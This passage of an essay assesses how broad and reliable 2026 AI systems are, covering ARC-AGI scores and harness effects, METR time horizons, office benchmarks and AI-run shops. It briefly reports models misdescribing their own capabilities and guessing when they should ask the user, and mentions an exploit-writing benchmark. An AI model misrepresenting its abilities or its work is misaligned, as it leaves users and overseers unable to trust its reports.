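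Tools shouldn't count when they solve the problem that is meant to test the system. Stein's classification includes tools for making phone calls. If an agent phones an accountant and copies down the answer, the accountant has solved the problem. A chess engine is a harder case. Language models play chess poorly, but a model that can run code could download an engine and beat any human. The system would then play superb chess, but this would show only that the model can find and install software. It would be more impressive if the model had written the engine itself. That is becoming more likely, at least for simpler tools, since Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the new tool packages published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

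### Four profiles

Instead of choosing a single label, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate a system on four scales from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are, so that a physical street counts for more than a simulated game. Goal complexity rises when a system can break a goal into subgoals and balance them. Generality is the range of roles, contexts and tasks in which the system operates effectively. They rate four systems:

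| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo can affect only a game, and its one goal is to win. ChatGPT-3.5 (2022) needs a person to start each task and check the output, and it affects the world only through what its readers do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) can carry out long sequences of actions and operate a computer. Waymo's car is rated highest on autonomy and efficacy because it drives without human control among other road users, and its actions are often irreversible.

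From ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three of the four ratings go up. Tools can't be credited with the whole increase, since the two systems also run on different neural networks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute the rise in goal complexity to stronger reasoning. They also think that access to outside knowledge can raise goal complexity, because the system no longer depends only on what it learned in training. Stein disagrees, arguing that goal complexity depends on the model, its context and its memory, while autonomy depends on how people configure the system, for example whether it must ask permission before each step. In Stein's account, tools determine only which actions are possible. That seems right about autonomy, although without tools a system would have little to do between prompts.

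Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at level 3 for generality, meaning that they succeed in several domains that require different cognitive abilities. Level 4 requires success in the majority of human cognitive domains. The equal ratings seem odd, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of generality mentions economically valuable tasks, and Claude could attempt more of those. ChatGPT-3.5 could explain how to book a train ticket, while Claude with a browser could try to book one.

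There are good arguments for the rating. The definition requires a system to operate *effectively*, and a browser lets a model try to book a ticket without making it reliable at doing so. The Humanity's Last Exam scores also fit the idea that a model's range comes mostly from its network. And because level 3 covers everything from a few domains to just under half of them, a system can become much more general and still be at level 3.

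But later results show that tools can let a model do new kinds of work. A system that goes from passing 30% of practical document tasks to passing 88% may become useful for them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports substantial progress on tests in which the model controls robots, which it couldn't do without tools. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically for robot control on one such test, which uses a simulated two-armed robot. In these cases the network apparently already had much of the necessary understanding, and the tools let it use that understanding. Level 3 was therefore a fair rating for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose tools were new and whose network was much weaker, but a stronger model could move up a level when it gets tools.

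A bigger problem for classification is that the scale measures how many kinds of work a system covers, but not how well it copes with situations its makers didn't foresee. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a higher generality rating than Waymo's car because it works in more domains, even though a person has to check the chatbot's output and the car drives passengers through cities by itself.

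## Can tool-using models handle tasks nobody prepared them for?

The hardest part of applied broad intelligence to check in a language model is whether it can handle situations its developers didn't foresee. Anyone can list the kinds of work a model does, and logs record whether a person stepped in. But judging whether a task is new to a model requires knowing what was in its training data, which includes much of the public internet, and nobody has read all of that. By the developer-aware measure, a task is already familiar if the network processed it in training, even if no employee at the company ever looked at it.

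Choosing a recent task doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its model GPT-5.6 Sol completed a challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ends. The training data can't have covered that game, but it could have included a great deal about the first *Slay the Spire*, so the type of task probably wasn't new.

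Researchers can get around this by writing new tasks and keeping them secret, or by giving the model problems that nobody has solved.

### Coloured grids

Chollet's ARC tests take the first approach. In ARC-AGI-1, the original version from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives typical rules, such as moving objects as if gravity pulled them down, or removing everything except the largest structure. The rule changes from one task to the next, so memorizing old answers doesn't help. The tasks need no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas about objects and geometry.

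ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the format but requires longer chains of reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the third test, people take about 30 seconds over a task from the first version and about 300 seconds over one from the second. The designers tried the ARC-AGI-2 tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure people can solve all of them. Another aim, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), was to make the tasks harder to solve by brute force. The program that won the first ARC competition, in 2020, had solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks by searching through combinations of operations its programmers had written by hand.

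Official scores on both tests come from private tasks. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. That December, ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

However, developers can prepare a model for hidden tasks without seeing them. A company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, and then train on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, any hidden one is likely to resemble something in training. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this has happened to the first two tests, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as arrays of digits, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Those are the colours ARC uses, but the testers' prompt mentioned neither ARC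 nor its colour code. This shows that the model had trained on ARC material, but not how much that raised its score.

A high ARC score doesn't require a broad system, either. Cognizant trained a network with only 75 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on ARC data alone. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks but couldn't answer a question in English. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in that year's competition, and the best reached 91.25%. An ARC score is therefore evidence of breadth only if nobody built the system for the test.

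### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the fixed grids with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a bucket and another pours paint, and the player has to discover that the aim is to copy a picture shown in the top left corner. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

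There are 25 public games for demonstration and 110 hidden ones. ARC Prize uses half of the hidden games to test commercial models. These models run on their developers' computers, which creates a small risk of leaks that ARC Prize accepts. It reserves the other half for its competition. The designers made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different rules. They also checked that the games differ from each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

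The score compares the system's number of moves with a person's. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the system needs *a* moves, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above full credit. A system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Levels it doesn't finish score zero, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that reasoning between moves isn't penalized.

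The table shows how quickly the scores rose. Most of the figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are for hidden games, run with either the standard harness ARC Prize uses for every model or one with the developer's own settings.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness (%) | ARC-AGI-3, developer's settings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3 | – | – |
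| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5 | 7.8 | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 30.2 | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100 |

The early failures were partly due to the models' training. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. The models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Pong. GPT-5.5 thought a game about combining keys was Breakout, because it saw what could be bricks and a paddle, and wasted its moves on that theory. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had learned to turn the bucket and pour by its sixth move, but it never worked out that it should combine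 these actions to copy the picture.

### What OpenAI's harness preserves

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games, depending on what it could remember from one move to the next.

OpenAI first examined this in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The model writes private reasoning before each move, but the standard harness deleted it after every move and kept only the record of moves and the short notes in the model's visible replies. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. As a result, the model had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI's settings keep the private reasoning and replace the history with a summary when it gets too long (OpenAI calls this compaction). With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

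OpenAI's harness uses the same settings as ChatGPT and Codex, the company's programming tool. Those settings contain nothing about ARC's games, so the gap doesn't mean that engineers slipped solutions into the harness. By contrast, researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a further game. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that harnesses written for particular games don't measure progress towards AGI, since their success doesn't carry over to unseen games.

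Users can set how much GPT-6 Astra reasons before each move. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its score with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on this setting. With OpenAI's settings, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with the reasoning effort set to "none". The model could evidently work out the games with little reasoning per move as long as it kept its earlier reasoning, so the lower scores with the standard harness mostly measure how well it takes notes.

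That is still a real ability. ARC Prize points out that the standard harness gives a model all the information it needs to solve each game. Some models also depend on their developers' settings much less than others. In ARC Prize's December results, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness and 97.7% with Anthropic's settings. Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with Google's settings.

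The higher scores are the relevant ones for classifying a whole system, because people use these models with memory switched on, and human testers also remembered their reasoning between moves. But progress over time has to be measured with the same harness throughout. On the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. The rise from 7.8% to 99.9% reflects both a better model and a better harness.

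### How strong is the human baseline?

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person solves them all. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, lists results for the 25 public games that add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, and two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

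The baseline is also above average ability. For each level, ARC Prize takes roughly the median number of moves among the players who completed it, so those who gave up don't lower the standard. Until April 2026 it used the second-best player, but it found that one lucky early choice could decide the score. GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's settings, beat the newer baseline on 96% of levels and used on average 52% fewer moves per level. Even its 62.7% with the standard harness, on the harder hidden games, is probably better than an average tester would score.

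The choice of games favoured people, because ARC Prize tested 414 candidates, revised or dropped those that people found too hard, and kept 135. Other conditions favoured the models. People had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and no scratch pad, whereas a model could write any amount of reasoning. The models now learn the games in fewer moves than people do, but the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while a human attempt cost about $13 in fees, plus a $5 bonus for each success.

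ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected the number of moves to keep separating people from AI even after AI could finish the games. In April, it had called its human data the "receipt" for its claim that AGI didn't exist yet, but five months later that gap between people and AI had closed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize saw meaningful progress towards generalization in the result but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games, unlike the real world, are small and closed, with fixed rules and definite goals. It had already said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

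### Were the games still new?

The hidden games were new to the models, but by the summer of 2026 the type of game was no longer new. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public, and a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games, as with the grids. ARC Prize tries to discount scores that come from such targeted training, but it can't inspect the training data.

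Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, offers a partial check. The Decoder reports that Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on data from the same genre, although the test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's higher ARC-AGI-3 score to stronger logical reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right.

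The dispute matters because it bears on a theory in the ARC-AGI-3 paper. The paper argues that reasoning models succeed in fields that their training covered thoroughly and where answers can be checked exactly. It argues that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field in this way. If the theory is right about the models, they should have kept struggling with games that need no outside knowledge and resemble nothing online. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, so either developers made such games familiar through training or the theory underestimated the models. The score counts against the theory only to the extent that OpenAI hadn't prepared for the format.

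I would expect preparation to explain some of the rise and real flexibility to explain a good deal of it.

The hidden games were built to differ from the public ones, so a model probably could not score near 100% by relying only on resemblance between them. Witness also covers only one model, which was released before the largest jump in scores.

### Proofs of open problems

Open mathematical problems don't have to be kept secret to test a model fairly, because an answer that nobody has found can't be in the training data. AI systems solved several in 2026, including the cycle double cover conjecture, which OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving.

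The conjecture concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines called edges. A cycle is a route along the edges that returns to its starting point without passing through any other point twice. The frame of a cube, for example, is a graph, and the borders of its six faces are cycles. Every edge borders exactly two faces, so the six cycles together cover every edge exactly twice. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles that does this. A bridge is an edge whose removal would disconnect the points at its two ends, so it can't be part of any cycle. If a bridgeless graph can be drawn flat without crossing lines, its faces provide the cycles, as with the cube. No general argument was known for the many graphs that can't be drawn that way. George Szekeres and Paul Seymour posed the problem independently in the 1970s.

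The proof was new, but people contributed the question, the definitions and about half a century of partial results, all of which the model could have seen in training. OpenAI credits the model with the solution but doesn't describe what its staff did, such as how they set up the problem or chose among attempts. Any such help would reduce the credit the system deserves. But nobody had the answer in advance, whereas the engineer in Chollet's IQ-test example already had the answers.

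People had a more visible part in other proofs. Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "helped solve" long-standing problems. A joint proof is weaker evidence of what the AI system can do, since the mathematician may have supplied the decisive idea.

The proofs are strong evidence that models can produce results their developers didn't have. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of work, because mathematics meets both conditions in the ARC-AGI-3 paper. Models train on an enormous amount of it, and a proof can be checked, so a system can make many attempts and discard the failures. Most practical work, such as writing to an angry customer in the right tone or reorganizing an office to run better, has no such check. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize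 team reads the proofs as a sign that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once people have formalized them. The team plans its next test, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027 and intends it to require new ideas.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results also show that success on one kind of new task is a poor predictor of success on another. It proved the conjecture but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. With OpenAI's settings, it scored 38.3% on the public games, still below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

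### What carries over to the next task

A person who solves an unfamiliar problem usually handles the next similar one faster. ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of learning only within a single game, where later levels build on earlier ones. A model starts each new game without its notes from the previous one. Human testers played about nine games in a session, so they could get used to the format and explore better in later games, but they could carry over little else because the designers made every game different.

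Current memory methods differ mainly in where they store what a system has learned:

- **In the context.** OpenAI's compaction keeps a summary of the work so far. It raises scores considerably, but a summary can leave out a detail that turns out to matter later.
- **In a searchable record.** The Duke harness keeps the full history of a game and lets the model search it by writing code. It solved the three public games its designers had studied, with about as many moves as people needed. Faisal reports that a similar approach by Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place among the papers in the 2026 competition.
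- **In software.** In a setup that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols.
- **In the network's weights.** Some competition entries use test-time training, which adjusts the network during the test. This method reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks in 2024, when it was a breakthrough, and Nvidia's winning entry used it to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2 a year later.

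Of these, only test-time training changes the network itself, as practice changes a person. But an adjustment to one puzzle's rule helps little with the next puzzle, which has a different rule. The other methods store text or code that the model has to find and read again. This can also work across tasks if the harness saves the files, which is how the research agents Stein describes make progress on long projects. A saved route-finding program would help with the next maze, but it wouldn't give the model a better sense of which mazes are worth trying to solve that way unless the model had written that down as well.

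None of these results shows a system steadily improving at a kind of work through its own experience, as an apprentice does. When a new model handles a task that the previous one couldn't, it is usually because its developers trained it on more data. Waymo likewise used a software recall to change how its cars handle closed freeway lanes.

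## How evenly and reliably do these models perform across kinds of work?

Open mathematical problems and ARC's games test whether a model can handle something new, but they are poor evidence of how wide a range of work it can do or how often a person has to step in. The best public evidence on both questions comes from benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with agreed scoring) that researchers have built from ordinary paid work.

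### Long jobs on a computer

OSWorld 2.0 is a set of 108 tasks that a model must complete in desktop programs and on websites. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. The tasks average about 27 checkpoints each. The partial score gives credit for every checkpoint the model passes, while the full score counts only the tasks in which it passes all of them.

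In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* with a partial score of 77.67%, but its full score was lower because it completed only 44.33% of the tasks. The full score matters more to someone who delegates work, because a person has to find and fix what went wrong in the other 56%. More reasoning didn't reliably help. When the testers raised Opus 5 from "high" effort to the next setting up, its partial score rose by about four points but its full score fell by more than three.

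OpenAI reports partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.2% for Opus 5 on the tasks that work without internet access. It reports no full score for either model.

*OSWorld2.0*, the June 2026 paper in which Yuan, Zhou and colleagues introduced the test, reports that the models of that time lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checking their work. They rarely had trouble with clicking or coding. Most of these failures were failures to keep track of a long task, which a shorter test would miss. On the earlier OSWorld-Verified, GPT-5.4 had already scored 75.0%, above the human score of 72.4%, according to OpenAI results reported by DevStyler.

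### Office and professional work

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, covers 44 occupations, including software developers, lawyers and nurses. Judges compare a model's work with that of an experienced professional. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives examples of the tasks, including replying to a dissatisfied customer who wants to make a return and checking purchase orders for inconsistent prices. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, had a win rate of 47.6%. GPT-5.4 later won or tied in 83.0% of comparisons, according to DevStyler, though the two figures may count ties differently.

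The comparisons behind the 83% figure show only which piece of work the judges preferred, and a model can win with a document that still needs correcting. The figure therefore doesn't establish that the models had matched professionals across much of office work by early 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* pointed out that one of OpenAI's own economic-work benchmarks was missing from the GPT-6 Astra launch, and the published results contain no GDPval score. OpenAI has since replaced GDPval internally with GDPval v2, which uses longer projects from consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2 by 6.2 points, but gives neither model's score.

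Two other benchmarks measure whether models complete the work. Agents' Last Exam consists of professional assignments with several steps, and AutomationBench tests models on office processes. The table compares the results OpenAI published for these tests in September 2026 with its results in mathematics and computer security.

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Claude Opus 5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
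|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning known software flaws into working attacks | 78.5 | 70 | 100 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0 | 73.2 | 97.6 |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Long jobs on a computer, partial score | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Multistep professional assignments | 53.6 | 55.5 | 59.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work in a command line | 37.3 | 52.6 | 57.9 |
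| AutomationBench | Office processes | 18.1 | 26.9 | 41.4 |

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. It also scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that this comparison uses partial credit, and that Fable's score covers only 113 of the 122 tasks because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model was used.

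### A jagged profile

Researchers call an AI system's abilities jagged when they are above human level on some tasks and below it on others. The table alone doesn't show that these models are jagged, because percentages on different tests aren't comparable. A model could score 41% on AutomationBench and 98% on FrontierMath simply because AutomationBench is the harder test.

Very few people could solve any FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, whereas a skilled office worker finishes a typical OSWorld 2.0 task in an hour or two. So the model is nearly perfect at something most people can't do at all, yet it often fails to finish work that many people do for a living. GPT-5.6 Sol's results were even odder, at 83% in research mathematics and 18% in office processes.

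Performance is also uneven within a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks at the company without human help. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. A good engineer who could do one of these tasks would probably manage the others. In people, ability at one task is a fair guide to ability at similar tasks, which is roughly what *g* summarizes, but it is a much worse guide for these agents.

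A computer can check whether an attack on software works, just as it can check a proof, but most office work can't be checked this way. This helps explain why the models perform unevenly, and it suggests that progress should be slower on office work. Progress there can still be fast, since AutomationBench scores more than doubled between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which came out about two months apart.

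### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures reliability in units of human working time. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, timed on human experts, at which a model is likely to succeed at a given rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed.
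2. It gives the model the same task, with tools, six times.
3. It fits a curve to the results for all the tasks, in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The success curve is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β* ln(*h*/*t*), where *p* is the chance of success, *h* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the time a human takes, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points give a *β* of about 0.58. The model should then succeed at a two-hour task about 63% of the time, and reach 95% reliability only on tasks that take a person about two minutes or less.

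That last figure is an extrapolation, and probably a bad one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The general lesson from Opus 4.5 still holds, because its measured time horizons at 50% and 80% success already differ by a factor of more than ten.

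*GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, makes a similar claim about GPT-6 Astra, giving it 12 hours of independent work at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. These look like an older model's figures. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that 12 hours was METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. Before GPT-6 Astra existed, METR's 80% figure for the leading model was already 70 minutes. Huxiu also misreads the time horizon, which measures the difficulty of a task rather than how long the model works. A model that finishes a 12-hour task usually does so several times faster than a person.

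Even for Opus 4.6, the estimate was very uncertain. METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could establish an upper limit on its ability. METR (2026) also found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Since May 2026, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

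GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on each task, and much of the unreliability comes from uneven performance across tasks that look equally long.

In May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is too low to show reliability, and that METR's graph covers only software work. On the first point, METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher levels, which it can't measure without many more short tasks. But a new model can improve at one level and not the other. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, while its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

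### From test tasks to real ones

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most work. In November 2026 it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The models kept improving on the checkable tasks but did worse on those that required judgement. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

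OpenAI's internal figures come closest to measuring a time horizon for real work. In October 2026 agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The 50% horizon for this work must therefore be around two hours, compared with METR's 12 hours for a model released eight months earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle, and that the gap is widening.

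Naam is right about the direction, but the two sets of hours aren't equivalent. METR times contractors who have never seen the project, and it acknowledges that someone who does the job every day would be faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own staff, a task it estimates at three hours could take a newcomer a day. Correcting for this would close part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

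### Small errors over a long task

Long tasks are hard because each step adds a chance of failure. If a system gets each step right with probability *s*, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result, it completes *n* steps with probability *s* to the power *n*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 250 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 78% | 37% |
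| 99.99% | 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An OSWorld 2.0 task takes an agent more than 250 steps on average. An agent that makes an uncorrected mistake on 1% of steps would finish about one task in twelve. To finish 90% of them, it could make only one uncorrected mistake in roughly 2,400 steps.

Real agents do better than this formula suggests, because they can notice and fix mistakes, as when a model reads an error message and rewrites its code. Their mistakes also cluster. If Opus 5 had passed each of a task's 27 checkpoints independently, at its average rate of about 78%, it would have fully completed around one task in a thousand. It completed 44% of them, and earned about 60% of the credit on average on the rest. This is the pattern to expect if a model either keeps track of the whole task or loses track of some part, such as a constraint in the instructions, and gets everything that depends on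 it wrong.

Clustered failures would be easier to manage if users knew in advance which tasks would fail. AA-AnalystAgent, a test by the company Artificial Analysis that uses real spreadsheets and reports, gives some idea of how predictable a model is. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five of its attempts. The model could have a 91% chance of getting each question right, or it could always get 62.5% of them right and sometimes fail on the rest. In the second case, users could work comfortably with the model after learning its limits, but in the first they would have to check everything it produced.

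### Guessing

Users have less checking to do when a model declines to answer instead of guessing. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 factual questions correctly. Of the remaining 40, the first guesses wrongly on 24 and declines 16, while the second guesses wrongly on two and declines 38. Both get the same number right, but users can rely on nearly every answer the second one gives.

OpenAI reports progress on a related fault, models misdescribing their own capabilities. In one of the company's evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was about a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to do this. On long tasks, guessing what the user wants may do more harm. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which the task was to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The previous model worked for more than 13 minutes and delivered a finished site, whereas GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask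 which industry the person was moving into. An early question like this can prevent a much bigger interruption later.

### A shop under AI management

Running a business takes much longer than the few hours a benchmark lasts. In April 2026 Andon Labs, the company behind the Vending-Bench simulation, opened a real shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent called Luna in charge, with $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, the logo and the interior design, and hired two people. It also failed to schedule anyone for opening day, but found an employee who could come in at the last minute.

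The AI-run shop had lost $62,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. The loss alone is weak evidence that the AI managed it badly, because rent is $7,500 a month, new shops often lose money under human owners, and nobody ran a comparison shop. The founders hadn't expected it to be lucrative.

Luna's mistakes are more informative. It approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. When employees arrived late, which happened 27 times, it told them not to worry. It offered one worker an advance through a payment account it didn't have, and posted another's salary in a public channel. Few of these decisions were difficult. Granting a day off is kind and normal, and becomes a mistake only when nobody else is on the rota. Luna handled each message sensibly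 enough but lost track of what the shop needed, much as the agents in OSWorld 2.0 lost track of constraints.

People stepped in throughout. Staff at Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits, and they review Luna's messages. The company formally employs the shop's workers, one of whom, Kaia Rivera, said she had to "boss the boss more than in a normal situation" because Luna forgot things. In August, after repeated warnings, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

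Sonnet 4.6 was not the strongest model even when the shop opened, so a newer one might do better. A second experiment suggests the difficulty remains. In *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) found in November that the café sold to fewer than ten customers on most days, and that on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

### Broad but shallow?

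In 2025 Marcus proposed calling systems like these "broad, shallow intelligence". He thought language models could attempt too many kinds of problem to count as narrow AI but were too unreliable to count as AGI. By *broad* he meant the range of problems a system can attempt, whereas Chollet uses the word for flexibility in unforeseen situations. By *shallow* he meant that the answers have the right kind of language without the understanding behind it. He thought the systems could do many kinds of work but had mastered none, though a model could seem deep by reproducing somebody's analysis from the internet.

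These models are clearly broad, since a single one now gets substantial scores on nearly all the tests it takes in law, medicine, mathematics, spreadsheets and office software.

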